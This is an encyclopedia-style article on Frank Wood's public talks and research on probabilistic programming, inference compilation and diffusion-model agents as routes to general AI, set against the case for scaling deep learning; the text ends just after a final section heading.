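# Frank Wood's public talks on routes to general AI and on risk

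## Frank Wood and the record of his talks

Frank Wood is a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia (UBC) in Vancouver. His field is probabilistic programming, in which a programmer describes how data came about and the computer works back from the data to their causes. From about 2014 to 2021 he lectured on it to statisticians, programming-language researchers and, in 2015, a conference on general AI. General AI means a system that can learn and carry out the wide range of tasks people can. His talks bear on a debate in AI research at the time about whether bigger neural networks would be enough to reach general AI, or whether machines would also need explicit models of the world.

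Wood ran companies before he became an academic. His *Curriculum Vitae for Faculty Members* (2022) lists a computer science degree from Cornell in 1996, an image-search start-up called ToFish! from 1998 to 2000, a period at America Online, and a doctorate from Brown University in 2007. In UBC Computer Science's interview *Monumental potential* (2022), he recalled starting in physics because he wanted to know how the world worked, then moving to computer science to build a machine that could understand it. At Brown he concentrated on computational neuroscience. After a postdoctoral post in London, he joined Columbia as an assistant professor of statistics (2009 to 2012), then moved to Oxford (2013 to 2018). UBC hired him in April 2018.

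At Oxford he worked on Anglican, a probabilistic programming language that borrows most of its syntax from Clojure. The speaker biography for Wood (2018) on the website of NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, calls him Anglican's "original architect", but on his own home page Wood describes himself as one of its initial developers. DARPA, a US Department of Defense research agency, partly funded his work on probabilistic programming from 2014 to 2018.

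In Vancouver, Wood founded a research group, the Pacific Laboratory for Artificial Intelligence (PLAI), and co-founded Inverted AI, which sells simulation technology to developers of self-driving cars. He also holds a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, a post funded by the Canadian government's AI strategy. CIFAR's *Frank Wood* dates the appointment to 2018 and its renewal to 2024, but Wood's CV gives a start date of May 2019. With the renewal, he moved from Mila, the AI institute in Montreal, to Amii, its counterpart in Alberta. Amii's announcement (2024) lists artificial general intelligence among the things PLAI's research is meant to advance, but this is the institute's wording, not Wood's. The group now works mostly on deep generative models, neural networks that learn from examples to produce data such as images, video or actions. *PLAICraft* (He, Weilbach and colleagues, 2025) describes one recent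 project, a collection of Minecraft play.

### The basic ideas, with a thermometer

Wood's UBC teaching slides, *Introduction to probabilistic programming*, include an example that can be followed without mathematics. Somebody wants to know how warm some water is but has only an inexact thermometer. The water has been sitting out, so it is probably near room temperature, 22 degrees. The thermometer reads 25.

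This person knows only that the water is near 22 degrees, give or take a good deal, and that the thermometer shows the true temperature, give or take a little. Together these two statements make a generative model, which describes how a hidden cause (the temperature) produces the data we see (the reading). A simulator is a program that runs such a model. It picks a temperature at random, then picks a reading to go with it, and the next run produces a different pair. Simulators of traffic or particle collisions do the same with far more hidden causes.

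Running the model forwards shows which readings to expect if the water is at 25 degrees, which Wood calls the easy question. The hard question is how warm the water is given a reading of 25, and answering it is called inference. A crude method is to run the simulator many thousands of times, discard every run whose reading is not close to 25, and look at the temperatures in the runs that remain. They cluster slightly below 25 because of the prior expectation that the water is at room temperature. The spread of these temperatures is the posterior, the probability distribution over hidden causes given the data. This method discards most runs even in this simple case, and with a hundred hidden causes and a complicated observation, hardly any run would match.

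A probabilistic program is an ordinary program that can also draw random values and be conditioned on observed data. The programmer writes the model, and the language does the inference. Much of Wood's research is about how well the language can do this without waste.

Deep learning starts from examples instead of a description of how water and thermometers behave. A neural network, which is a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters, receives many readings paired with the correct temperatures, and a training procedure adjusts the parameters until the network's answers are good. The trained network then answers at once. The correct temperatures for training have to come from another source, such as a better thermometer or the simulator, which generates each reading from a known temperature. Inference compilation joins the two halves of Wood's work by training a network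 on a program's own simulated runs so that later inference is fast.

Scaling means improving neural networks mainly by adding data, computing power and parameters. It would not help with a thermometer, but it has helped a great deal with text and images, so anyone arguing for explicit models has to account for it.

### Which talks left a trace

Wood's CV lists his invited talks, tutorials, keynotes and panels up to October 2022. It is a good starting point but omits a filmed talk from 2014. For several of the listed talks, only the title survives.

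| Date | Talk | Occasion | Surviving evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2014 | "A new approach to probabilistic programming inference" | Workshop at the research station BIRS in Banff, Canada | Video |
| 24 July 2015 | "Probabilistic Programming" | Keynote, Artificial General Intelligence conference (AGI-15), Berlin | Video and slides |
| December 2015 | "Probabilistic Programming" | Tutorial, NeurIPS | Slides, abstract, video |
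| Summer 2016 | "Probabilistic Programming" | PPAML summer school, Portland | Slides, in a copy on another site |
| 21 June 2017 | "Probabilistic Programming and Inference Compilation", subtitled "How I Learned to Stop Worrying and Love Deep Networks" | Keynote, PLDI, Barcelona | Abstract; a note that media are attached |
| 2017 | The same title | CIFAR Learning in Machines and Brains, Long Beach | Title in the CV |
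| December 2018 | "Challenges at the confluence of deep learning and probabilistic programming" | Bayesian deep learning workshop, NeurIPS, Montreal | Title in the CV; speaker biography |
| 2019 | "Beyond Deep Learning" | Keynote, CrossOver AI, Vancouver | Title in the CV |
| 30 January 2020 | "Artificial Intelligence: The next decade" (panel) | UBC Robson Square, Vancouver | Video; announcement; short report |
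| November 2020 | "Deep Probabilistic Programming: Case Studies and Industrial Opportunities" | Keynote, BC's AI Showcase, online | Title in the CV |
| 2021 | "What is Deep Probabilistic Programming?" | Huawei-UBC workshop, online | Title in the CV |
| 14 October 2024 | "Approximate Bayesian Inference, Algorithms, and Diffusion Models; Is Our Gig Up?" | Seminar, University of Edinburgh | Abstract |

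None of the recordings comes with a public transcript.

The Berlin keynote matters most for general AI because Wood gave it at AGI-15, a conference on the subject. The conference's *Schedule* (2015) lists him from 9 to 10:15 on the Friday, a day after Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a keynote on deep learning. That evening Wood added an impromptu tutorial on Anglican. The keynote's title doesn't show what he told this audience, since ten of the talks and tutorials in his CV, from Imperial College in 2014 to Buenos Aires in 2018, are called simply "Probabilistic Programming". Any link he drew to general AI has to come from the slides or the video. The programme doesn't show what he thought about risk either. He was not among the speakers at the next day's session on motivation and safety, but his absence reflects only where the organisers had placed him.

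Wood's 2014 talk in Banff, *A new approach to probabilistic programming inference*, has the same title as a technical paper he published that year with Jan-Willem van de Meent and Vikash Mansinghka. The talk was very likely about the algorithm in that paper.

The NeurIPS tutorial is unusually well documented. Wood put the audience at over two thousand. In the conference's abstract for *Probabilistic Programming*, he argues that the approach could let more people build and understand their own models and could speed up work on new inference algorithms. He does not mention general AI there. Wood's *Tutorial*, a video page at Microsoft, carries the same abstract. The slides, Wood's *Probabilistic Programming* (2015), go slightly further, pairing "cognitive process" with "behavior" in a list of what such programs can model. Wood presumably explained the pairing in the talk. The slides show only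 that he considered modelling minds within reach of the method, not how near he thought it was.

The same caution applies to the 2016 summer school, part of the DARPA programme that funded him. According to PPAML (2016), it ran from 25 July to 5 August and covered two languages, one of them Anglican. Wood's slides, *Probabilistic Programming* (2016), survive only as a copy on a presentation-sharing site, with some of the formulas scrambled. They end by comparing two kinds of learning, as part of his case for the approach.

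An abstract is better evidence of a position than a title, because it contains whole sentences that the speaker wrote, but it shows only what the speaker planned to say. In the abstract for *Probabilistic Programming and Inference Compilation*, a talk at PLDI, a leading conference on programming languages, Wood (2017) writes that probabilistic models "underlie modern attacks on the problem of artificial intelligence" and promises to show what happens when they are combined with deep learning. So by June 2017 he was publicly in favour of combining the two. He used the title again that year for a CIFAR research programme on learning, and a shortened form of it in Boston in 2018. He probably made much the same case each time, but the part about general AI could well have differed between a talk for programming-language researchers and one for people who study learning in brains, and no record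 survives to check. The record of his 2018 NeurIPS workshop talk is similarly thin. The organisers' page still lists the title as "TBC 1", and the real title appears in Wood's CV.

"Beyond Deep Learning" (2019) is among the worst documented talks on the list. The title could refer to an attack on deep learning, an extension of it, or a survey of what comes next. The research statement in the same CV suggests an extension. In it, Wood hopes that probabilistic programming will yield models for perception, reasoning and action that "go beyond what current deep learning systems are thought to be capable of". He had also spent two years giving talks about learning to love deep networks, which makes an outright attack unlikely. None of this evidence shows what he said in Vancouver.

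### The Robson Square panel

On 30 January 2020 Wood sat on a public panel in downtown Vancouver with Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and perhaps the best-known critic of relying on deep learning alone. PLAI's announcement, *Artificial Intelligence* (2020), describes a talk by Marcus about the coming decade, followed by a conversation with local experts, with the UBC computer scientist Kevin Leyton-Brown as moderator. Wood's CV calls the panel "The future of AI" and dates it to February, but January is correct, since that date also appears in the list of recordings kept by CAIDA, UBC's AI centre. The announcement wrongly dates Wood's doctorate to 1992, fifteen years too early, so official biographies need checking too.

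The line-up seems to have changed. PLAI announced Suzanne Gildert of the robotics company Sanctuary AI and Greg Mori of the bank-owned laboratory Borealis AI. Wood's CV lists neither of them but does list Chen Greif, another UBC computer scientist, who also appears in UBC Computer Science's report *The future of AI*.

In that report, which is a few sentences long, the department describes a lively discussion about where breakthroughs were coming from and which abilities might stay out of reach, but it doesn't quote Wood. Wood and Marcus both thought that deep learning needed something added, but sharing a stage is not evidence that they were allies. Only the video can show whether Wood agreed with Marcus that evening, argued with him or mostly took questions about self-driving cars.

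His keynote later that year is harder to trace. CAIDA's list has recordings of three themed streams and a panel from the AI Showcase on 25 November 2020, but no separate entry for Wood. The keynote's title mentions case studies and industrial opportunities, so it sounds like a talk for businesses rather than one about general AI.

### Interviews and later talks

The CV stops in October 2022, so later talks are recorded only where a host has put up a page. Two interviews add to the record. The earlier is an episode of the podcast *Talking Machines*, in which Wood discusses Anglican and Invrea, his company at the time. Audioboom's *ANGLICAN and Probabilistic Programming* (2016) dates the episode to 1 September 2016, and Robohub's *Talking Machines* (2016) reposted it in November. It exists only as audio.

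The 2022 interview with UBC Computer Science is more useful, because it is in print and in his own words. He describes his research as "using statistical modeling to develop artificial general intelligence that behaves like humans", and he proposes a test for an intelligent agent that he considers more refined than the Turing test. It uses Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace where people are paid for small online tasks such as labelling images. The agent has to earn money there while posing as a human worker, and it has to keep earning as the pay for automatable tasks falls to zero. The second condition matters most, because a program with one fixed skill would earn only until others automated the same task and the pay collapsed. To keep earning, an agent would have to keep learning new skills. That is close to the ordinary meaning of general AI, though the test covers only work that people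 can do at a screen.

Wood's latest talk with a public record is the one in Edinburgh. In the abstract, on the University of Edinburgh's *AIAI Seminar* (2024) page, he describes his field's path from hand-written models to learned ones and promises recent "inspiring (or worrying)" results that make him ask "where's the model?" The title, "Is Our Gig Up?", suggests he was worried that neural networks were taking over the work he and his colleagues had been doing by hand, rather than about the dangers of AI.

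## The case for probabilistic programming as a route to general AI

Wood argues that intelligent behaviour depends on models of how the world produces the data we see. Programs can express such models, and scientists and engineers have already written many of them as simulators. In his view, a language that also does the inference automatically lets far more people build and test models, which should lead to better ones sooner.

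Wood states the second and third steps outright in his slides and abstracts. The first is a reconstruction. He comes closest to it in the PLDI abstract, where he remarks that current attempts at AI rest on probabilistic models. That describes what researchers were using but leaves open whether intelligence requires such models. He may have gone further in the Berlin keynote, which has no transcript. His listeners there probably needed little persuading that the subject was relevant, since the AGI-15 programme also had a talk and a poster on probabilistic programming by other researchers.

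Wood may have linked probabilistic programming only faintly to general AI in his other talks because many machine learning researchers were wary of AI as a topic. Daniel Roy, a statistician at the University of Toronto, helped create Church, an early probabilistic programming language that came out of a cognitive science laboratory. In an interview with Luke Muehlhauser, *Daniel Roy on probabilistic programming and AI*, he said that he had always seen a deep connection between these languages and AI. But he found machine learning researchers "somewhat allergic to AI", so the pitch to them was usually about practical benefits. Wood's slides for the 2016 summer school fit this pattern, giving the field's goals as "Increase Productivity" and "Commodify Inference".

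### What programs can express

In the abstract for his NeurIPS tutorial, Wood notes that people can write these models as procedures to run, instead of in the mathematical notation statisticians traditionally use. This is one reason he thinks more people could build them.

How much probabilistic programming matters for AI depends on what its programs can describe. In the summer school slides, Wood lists pairs of hidden causes and observations: the text behind a distorted image, the scene behind a picture, the source code behind a program's output. Another pair is the "policy and world" behind an agent's observations and rewards (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). This pair comes closest to general AI, though it is only one line on a slide. For the source code example, he cites a paper he published with his student Yura Perov at the 2016 AGI conference.

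He takes another example, about reasoning about other minds, from Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman. Two friends want to meet but their phones are dead. Andreas prefers the pub and wonders where Noah will go, so he simulates Noah. Noah also prefers the pub but will go wherever Andreas goes, so the simulated Noah has to simulate Andreas, and so on. Both end up at the pub. The program is two short functions that call each other down to a fixed depth. BUGS, an older language for statistical models, couldn't express this program because it allows no branching and only loops of limited length.

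The second step is weak on its own, though. Any general-purpose programming language can express an intelligent program if one exists, but nobody has learned how to write one from that fact. The argument depends mostly on the third step.

### Making inference routine

An earlier set of Wood's slides has a flowchart of how people did machine learning at the time. The researcher formalises the problem, designs a model ("Read Papers, Do Math"), chooses an approximate inference algorithm, derives its update rules and codes it. If the result is slow or inaccurate, the researcher tries again. The chart's colours mark the different skills involved, and few people have all of them. A probabilistic programming language is meant to remove most of this work, because everybody shares the same inference engines.

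Wood makes the most ambitious version of the claim in his CV, where he hypothesizes that probabilistic programming languages will yield models beyond current deep learning. He says his research tests this hypothesis, and he expects the AI community to develop the new models "rapidly". The models are meant to cover perception, reasoning and action, which make up most of what an intelligent agent does, so the hypothesis is close to a claim about general AI, although he doesn't use that term there.

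He compares his aim with automatic differentiation. Training a neural network requires calculating how its error would change if each parameter moved slightly. Researchers used to derive formulas for these rates of change, called derivatives, by hand for each new design. Automatic differentiation tools compute the derivatives for almost any program, so a researcher can try an unusual design without doing the algebra. Wood thinks these tools arguably led to the deep learning revolution, and he wants to do the same for inference.

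The analogy works well for the researcher's time but less well for the computer's. Computing all the derivatives of a network's error takes only a few times as long as running the network once, but inference has no such bound. *An Introduction to Probabilistic Programming* (2018), a textbook Wood co-wrote, treats the difference between inference and running a program forwards as fundamental.

### A worked example

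Suppose a hidden number x follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the prior, the distribution before any data come in. An instrument gives a reading y, which is x plus normal noise that also has standard deviation 1. If y is 2, the exact posterior mean is 1, halfway between the prior mean and the reading, because the two are equally precise.

Most programs have no simple formula like this, so the language has to sample. The simplest method in Wood's slides is likelihood weighting, which he also calls "guess-and-check". The computer draws values of x from the prior and weights each by how well it explains the reading y, in this case by exp(−(y−x)²/2). The table shows the results for three draws, first with a reading of 2 and then with 6.

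| Draw of x | Weight if y = 2 | Weight if y = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 0.011 | 2.3 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| 0 | 0.135 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1 | 0.607 | 3.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Weighted average of x | 0.79 | 1.00 |
| Exact posterior mean | 1 | 3 |

For a reading of 2, three draws already give a tolerable answer, and more would improve it. For a reading of 6, the answer is badly wrong because a weighted average can't exceed the largest draw, and more draws help only slowly. About five sixths of the posterior lies above 2.3, but only about one prior draw in a hundred does, so blind sampling wastes nearly all its draws. With a hundred equally awkward hidden numbers instead of one, a blind run would get them all right about once in 10²⁰⁰ attempts.

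The slides then describe two methods that waste much less computation than guess-and-check. Sequential Monte Carlo runs many copies of the program side by side, pauses them at each observation, duplicates the promising ones and drops the rest. Metropolis–Hastings starts from one complete run and repeatedly alters it, mostly accepting changes that explain the data better. Both methods still start from scratch with every new observation.

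### Reading a CAPTCHA by drawing one

Wood's slides include a program for reading CAPTCHAs, the pictures of distorted letters that websites use to keep out automated visitors. The program, based on work by Vikash Mansinghka and colleagues, contains instructions for drawing letters, not for recognising them. It picks a random number of letters, chooses the letters and passes them to a renderer, which draws the picture. It then compares compressed versions of the drawing and the real image, treating any difference as noise.

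In the worked example, the text is x and the image is y. Inference in effect runs the renderer backwards, finding the strings whose drawings would look like the image. The approach is attractive because a short program can do a perceptual task and is easy to change. Mansinghka's group needed one extra line of code to handle CAPTCHAs with rotated letters. The drawback is speed, since conventional inference on one CAPTCHA takes 20 minutes according to Wood's slides.

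### Inference compilation

In *Inference Compilation and Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2016), Le, Baydin and Wood addressed the speed problem by training a neural network to suggest which values inference should try. The method has four steps.

1. Run the program forwards many times and record each pair (x, y). For CAPTCHAs, each pair is a string of letters and the picture drawn from it.
2. Train a network that takes y and returns a probability distribution over x, written q(x|y). Training minimises the average of −log q(x|y) over the simulated pairs, which is small when the network gives high probability to the x that really produced y.
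3. When a real observation arrives, draw guesses for x from q instead of from the prior.
4. Weight each guess by p(x, y)/q(x|y), where p(x, y) is the probability that the program itself would produce that pair, and average.

The second step works because minimising this average also minimises the average distance (measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence) between q and the exact posterior. This doesn't require knowing the posterior, because running the program forwards generates as many correctly labelled examples as the training needs.

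In the worked example, a perfectly trained network would respond to a reading of 6 with a normal distribution centred on 3, and every guess drawn from it would get the same weight. Suppose instead that a less well-trained network produces a normal distribution centred on 2.5, with standard deviation 1. Three typical guesses, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, get weights in the proportions 0.17, 0.78 and 1.28, and their weighted average is 3.00. The weights therefore correct the network's error, at least when the network is roughly right, whereas a single best guess from the network would go uncorrected.

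Different runs of a program can make different numbers of random choices, a difficulty that this example does not show. Le and colleagues handled it with a recurrent network, which processes a sequence step by step. The network follows the program as it runs and proposes a value at each random choice. The software adds new layers whenever it encounters a choice for the first time.

After training on about 16 million simulated examples, the system read a CAPTCHA in under a tenth of a second, while the group's own version of Mansinghka's method took minutes. On images that the programs had generated, in seven styles taken from six web services, its accuracy ranged from 91% to 99.9%.

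Real images were much harder. Le and colleagues collected 500 each from Wikipedia and Facebook, and at first the system read fewer than 10% of them. They then adjusted the program's assumptions about font size and image noise over several rounds until it read 81% of the Wikipedia images and 42% of the Facebook ones. They seem to have measured these rates on the same images that guided the adjustments, so accuracy on new images may be somewhat lower. Both rates are still far above the 1% at which security researchers consider a CAPTCHA scheme broken. The paper's summary, "If you can create instances of a Captcha, you can break it", is fair as long as the created instances look enough like the real ones.

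In the summer school slides, Wood uses this method to argue that nobody has to choose between two kinds of learning. A neural network trained on labelled examples is fast to use, but it needs a lot of labelled data and is hard to interpret. A written model needs no labels and people can read it, but inference is slow. He says compiled inference keeps the readable model, needs no labels and is fast to use, but training is slow (a day for CAPTCHAs). For the Wikipedia and Facebook results, the network needed no labels, but people still had to compare the program with real images to get the program right.

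### Etalumis and the particle simulator

A CAPTCHA program is a page of code, but *Etalumis* (Baydin, Shao and colleagues, 2019, with Wood as last-named author) applied the same method to Sherpa, a particle-collision simulator with nearly a million lines of C++. This is the best evidence for the second step of the argument, because physicists had written Sherpa for their own purposes and nobody had to rewrite it as a probabilistic program.

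The team routed Sherpa's requests for random numbers to the probabilistic programming system. During training, the system sends back ordinary random draws and records them. During inference, it sends values that the neural network proposes based on the observation. Sherpa already supported outside random number generators, which made the connection easier than it might be with other simulators.

The test problem was the decay of the tau lepton, a heavy relative of the electron. The task was to infer what had happened inside the collision from a simulated detector reading on a grid of 35 by 35 by 20 cells. The experiments involved about 25,000 hidden variables. The team trained a network of about 170 million parameters on 15 million simulated runs, using 1,024 nodes (separate computers) of the Cori supercomputer in California.

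To check the answers, they ran a form of Metropolis–Hastings, which took 115 hours on one node. The trained network took 30 minutes on 24 nodes, and its posteriors closely matched those from Metropolis–Hastings for the quantities that physicists care about. The paper gives the speed-up as 230 times, but this compares elapsed time on different amounts of hardware. In node-hours, the speed-up is roughly tenfold (115 against 12), and the faster run also had newer processors and drew fewer samples. Still, extra nodes would not easily close the gap in elapsed time, because Metropolis–Hastings makes its changes in sequence and is hard to spread over many machines.

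Neither figure includes training the network. At the average speed that Baydin and colleagues report for Cori, their twelve training passes through the data would take nearly two hours on 1,024 nodes, or about 1,800 node-hours. By that rough estimate, the network would have to analyze about eighteen collisions to save as much computing time as its training used. The Large Hadron Collider produces millions of collisions a second, so compilation makes good sense there. It makes less sense for one-off questions, which a general AI would often face.

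Etalumis also gives answers that people can inspect. Every inferred value belongs to a particular line of the simulator's code, so a physicist can see which process the system inferred. But the test collision also came from the simulator, so the experiment shows that inference works when the model is right. It did not test inference when the simulation differs from reality, a problem that had greatly reduced the CAPTCHA system's accuracy.

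### Limits of general inference

The most sweeping objection is a 2010 proof by Roy, Nathanael Ackerman and Cameron Freer that no algorithm can do inference for every probabilistic program. They constructed a program that is easy to run and produces two numbers between 0 and 1, and showed that no computer can work out the probabilities of one number given the other. An algorithm that could do this would also solve the halting problem, which is to tell for any program whether it will ever finish, and Alan Turing showed that no algorithm can do that.

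This rules out a perfect universal inference engine but does little to weaken Wood's case. In the interview with Muehlhauser, Roy called the program pathological and explained that adding smooth random noise to the observation makes inference computable again. Real measurements are noisy, and in a noisy world, he said, "many theoretical obstructions melt away". The thermometer, the CAPTCHA program and the worked example all have such noise.

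Computing time is a more serious obstacle, because a computable problem can still take too long to solve. Wood's slides give an example titled "A Hard Inference Problem". A few lines of Anglican set up a search for messages that produce a given MD5 hash, a short code that a scrambling function computes from a message. The function's designers meant it to be impractical to reverse. In principle a computer could try every message up to some length, but a language that could solve any such program quickly would break much of cryptography. So no general engine will be fast on everything, and the approach depends on the problems an intelligent agent meets being easier than this one. That is plausible, since people cope with them, but neither the slides nor the papers show it.

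Compilation moves much of the computation into training, but it has its own weaknesses. Several 2020 papers on the group's list, hosted by the University of British Columbia, fix problems. Saeid Naderiparizi and colleagues found that in programs with unbounded loops, existing methods could give estimates with infinite variance, meaning that a few rare runs with enormous weights can dominate the rest. Sherpa, for example, contains loops that redraw a value until it meets some condition. William Harvey and colleagues found that the networks could miss connections between choices far apart in a run. Andrew Warrington and colleagues dealt with simulators that crash on some inputs. The group had a remedy in each case, so none of these problems looks fatal, but they show that making inference automatic takes a lot of work.

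In 2016 Wood rated probabilistic programming tools as good enough for homework, prototypes, research and "small real-world applications", but warned that some models known to scale well did not scale well in these languages. His 2022 CV describes the languages as "on the cusp of becoming practically useful" for a wide range of problems, which is slow progress for a technology meant to repeat the success of automatic differentiation.

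The objection most relevant to general AI is that somebody has to write the model. Le and colleagues acknowledge that their method can overfit to the program itself, though not to a fixed set of training examples, because the program can always generate new ones. If the program is wrong about the world, the network learns the error, and the weights in the fourth step don't help because they correct towards the program's posterior. They advise making a model too broad rather than too narrow. This is sensible for fonts, where a person can look at the pictures and see what is missing, but much harder to follow for a model of everyday life.

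Etalumis offers a partial answer by borrowing models that experts have already built. Baydin and colleagues suggest doing the same in epidemiology, climate science and self-driving cars. But experts write simulators for fields they understand well, and nobody has written one for ordinary conversation or running a household. For these, the machine would have to learn the model as well as do the inference. Wood's hypothesis includes both learning models from unlabelled data and automatic inference, but the CAPTCHA and Sherpa experiments test only the inference.

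## How his route compares with scaling deep learning

Supporters of scaling would have the machine learn the model even in fields where experts could write one. The classic statement of this view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by trial and error from rewards. Sutton looked back over seventy years of AI research and saw the same pattern in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers built what they knew about the problem into their methods, which helped for a while, but then progress levelled off and cruder methods that could use more computing power overtook theirs. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997 mainly by searching through huge numbers of positions, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to program in human understanding of the game.

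Sutton's explanation is largely that computing power gets cheaper quickly. Methods that can use more of it therefore win over a period only slightly longer than a typical research project. He also thinks the world is too complicated for anyone to write down, so researchers should build in only the methods for discovering its structure.

A year later, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues quantified the idea in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). They found that a language model's prediction error falls roughly in proportion to N^(−0.076), where N is the number of parameters, provided that data and training time don't run short. Ten times the parameters cuts the error by about 16%. The gain is modest, but it held over several orders of magnitude, so a laboratory could plan around it. Hand-written models have no such curve. More computing power improves the inference, but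 if the programmer left something out of the model, the answer converges on the wrong value.

However, Sutton's essay counts against only one part of Wood's approach, the probabilistic program itself, which somebody has to write. Inference in the program uses both of the general methods Sutton recommends, search and learning. It is a search for likely causes, and inference compilation speeds it up by learning.

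### Deep networks in Wood's talks

Wood was publicly combining deep learning with probabilistic programs by 2017, as his PLDI abstract shows. He gives his reason more clearly in the teaching slides he made after moving to UBC. Under the heading "The AI/Repeated-Inference Challenge", he quotes Andreas Stuhlmüller and colleagues, who point out that people recognise words and scenes within a few hundred milliseconds. Sampling methods that start again with every observation are far too slow for that. An AI also has to answer the same kinds of question repeatedly, so it makes sense to train a network once and reuse it.

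The next slide sorts methods by two questions: whether people have a complete model, and whether they need to do inference once or repeatedly. Its layout seems to be this:

| | Complete model | No complete model |
|---|---|---|
| One-off inference | Probabilistic programming | ? |
| Repeated inference | Inference compilation | Unsupervised deep learning |

Unsupervised deep learning trains neural networks on unlabelled data. Elsewhere in the slides, Wood lists two probabilistic programming languages, Pyro and ProbTorch, under that heading. In these languages, a programmer can write part of a model and have a neural network learn the rest. So Wood had already assigned to deep learning the cases where nobody can write the whole model, which probably include most of everyday life.

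This is also a reason not to read his 2019 title "Beyond Deep Learning" as a rejection.

### From written programs to recorded behaviour

The five latest research posts on the website of PLAI, Wood's group, date from November 2022 to August 2026, and all concern diffusion models or Minecraft. A diffusion model is a neural network that learns to remove noise from examples. It can then produce a new image or video by starting from pure noise and removing the noise step by step.

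The change was gradual. In *Graphically Structured Diffusion Models* (2022), Christian Weilbach, William Harvey and Wood still specified which variables in a problem depend on which, and structured the network to match. By October 2024 the group was training video models on a single continuous stream of footage, without specifying the scene's structure in this way. PLAI's mission statement still includes probabilistic programming and Bayesian inference, so the group has not formally given up the older programme.

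These are joint papers, usually with a student as first author, so they are weaker evidence of Wood's personal views than his talks are. His 2024 Edinburgh abstract comes closest to explaining the change, but it describes the field and doesn't say why he changed his own research.

### PLAICraft

PLAICraft is both a dataset and the system that collects it. Players open Minecraft in a web browser, and a cloud computer runs the game while recording five streams: the screen, the game's sound, the player's microphone, the mouse and the keyboard. Each stream has timestamps precise to a millisecond, so a researcher can see that a player heard a shout, turned and then hit a key. Players receive no tasks, keep their belongings between sessions and can talk to anyone whose character is nearby.

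He and colleagues open the paper by saying that advances in deep generative models make it "increasingly plausible" to train human-level embodied agents. An embodied agent is an AI that perceives and acts continuously in a physical or simulated world. They started with imitation because free play has no overall score for reinforcement learning to maximise. They hope that a network trained on enough recordings will learn movement, conversation and planning together, without anyone writing a model of any of them.

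The first version of the paper, from May 2025, reported over 10,000 hours of play from more than 10,000 people. The November 2026 revision raises this to 13,300 hours and 18,117 people. The headcount is misleading because the median participant recorded one session of about four minutes, and 85% played for less than half an hour in total. He and his colleagues are releasing only the recordings of people who played for at least five hours, which total 5,525 hours.

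To test agents, the team wrote 48 prompts, each a spoken instruction or question at a particular moment in a recording. For 13 of them, the agent must press a key, such as A or the last letter of "stop". The other 35 need a spoken answer, such as the colour of a nearby sheep, the number of blocks in two piles, or what is in the middle of a chest the player saw earlier. The team sorted the prompts by a psychological classification of human abilities, including memory, vision and reasoning. But all 48 come from three sessions by one player, which is a narrow base for a test of general ability.

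The revised paper has the first model results. No public Minecraft agent could both hear and speak, so He and colleagues gave four open agents written transcripts and tried only the ten key-press prompts that the agents' controls allowed. Each agent had ten attempts at each prompt. OpenHA pressed exactly the right key in 17 of its 100 attempts, JARVIS-VLA in 1, and STEVE-1 and Open P2P in none. Mostly the agents pressed nothing. (Pressing nothing also scores better than pressing one wrong key, since the measure counts missing keys and extra keys alike.)

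These are poor results for agents that can do complicated tasks in Minecraft, but the test did not suit them well. Each attempt covered a single 50-millisecond action at the moment when the human player had responded. OpenHA and JARVIS-VLA are built on a language-and-vision model with about 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and Open P2P had not been trained on Minecraft. Wood and his colleagues do not report training an agent on PLAICraft itself, so the claim about human-level agents remains a forecast.

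They also plan to go beyond games. The same system could record people using a browser or office software, or controlling a robot remotely through a computer. An agent trained on such recordings would be much closer to the one in Wood's Mechanical Turk test, which has to earn its living by working on a computer.

### Mirror Learning

PLAICraft records what each player saw and pressed. Most recordings of human activity show a person from the outside, without that person's view or the commands that moved their hands. Mirror Learning is the group's attempt to use such recordings. PLAI's post *Mirror Learning* (2026) credits the work to Yunpeng Liu and colleagues under Wood's supervision. The group dates the post 7 August 2026, but the paper may be somewhat older, and the revised PLAICraft paper cites it only as 2026.

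The method has four steps.

1. An image tool marks the outline of the person or vehicle to learn from, called the demonstrator, in the learner's own video.
2. A video diffusion model generates what the demonstrator would have seen.
3. A second network, called an inverse dynamics model, compares successive frames of the generated video and works out which action would have caused the change.
4. The learner trains on these generated views and actions as if they were its own experience.

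The group first trained the video model in CARLA, a driving simulator that can supply every car's actual view to check the generated views against. It then applied the model, with no further training, to footage from robotaxis operated by the company May. In a few clips one robotaxi had filmed another, so the researchers could compare the generated view with the real one. PLAI was delighted with the match, and notes that the model produced plausible pedestrians although its training data had none. The group also trained a driving system on the generated data and got good results with Minecraft video. So far, though, the learner and the demonstrator have had the same sensors and controls. It would be much harder for a robot to learn from a human, whose body is different.

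According to PLAI, mirror data are "about half as effective" for training as real first-person data. The post doesn't define the measure. If it means that two hours of watching are worth one hour of doing, that is a very good trade, because footage of other people is plentiful and recordings made through a robot's own controls are expensive. PLAI adds that a learner could train both networks from its own experience, but elsewhere in the post it leaves this to future work for the video model. Inverted AI, Wood's company, holds the rights to a provisional patent application on the method.

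Other researchers had tried part of the idea earlier. *Diffusing in Someone Else's Shoes* (2024) describes a diffusion model that turns third-person images of a humanoid robot into first-person ones. Mirror Learning extends this to video and adds the actions.

The driving experiment looks a lot like inference compilation. A simulator produces pairs of hidden causes and observations (here, the demonstrator's view and the learner's view), and a network learns to infer the causes from the observations. The simulator, CARLA, is still a program that people wrote. But the experiment lacks the correction step, in which the original program weights each of the network's guesses, so an error in the generated video passes straight into the training data.

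### Who writes the world model

Most of the evidence on where Wood's original case and scaling differ dates from 2025 and 2026, after his last documented talk, and none of the arguments below are his.

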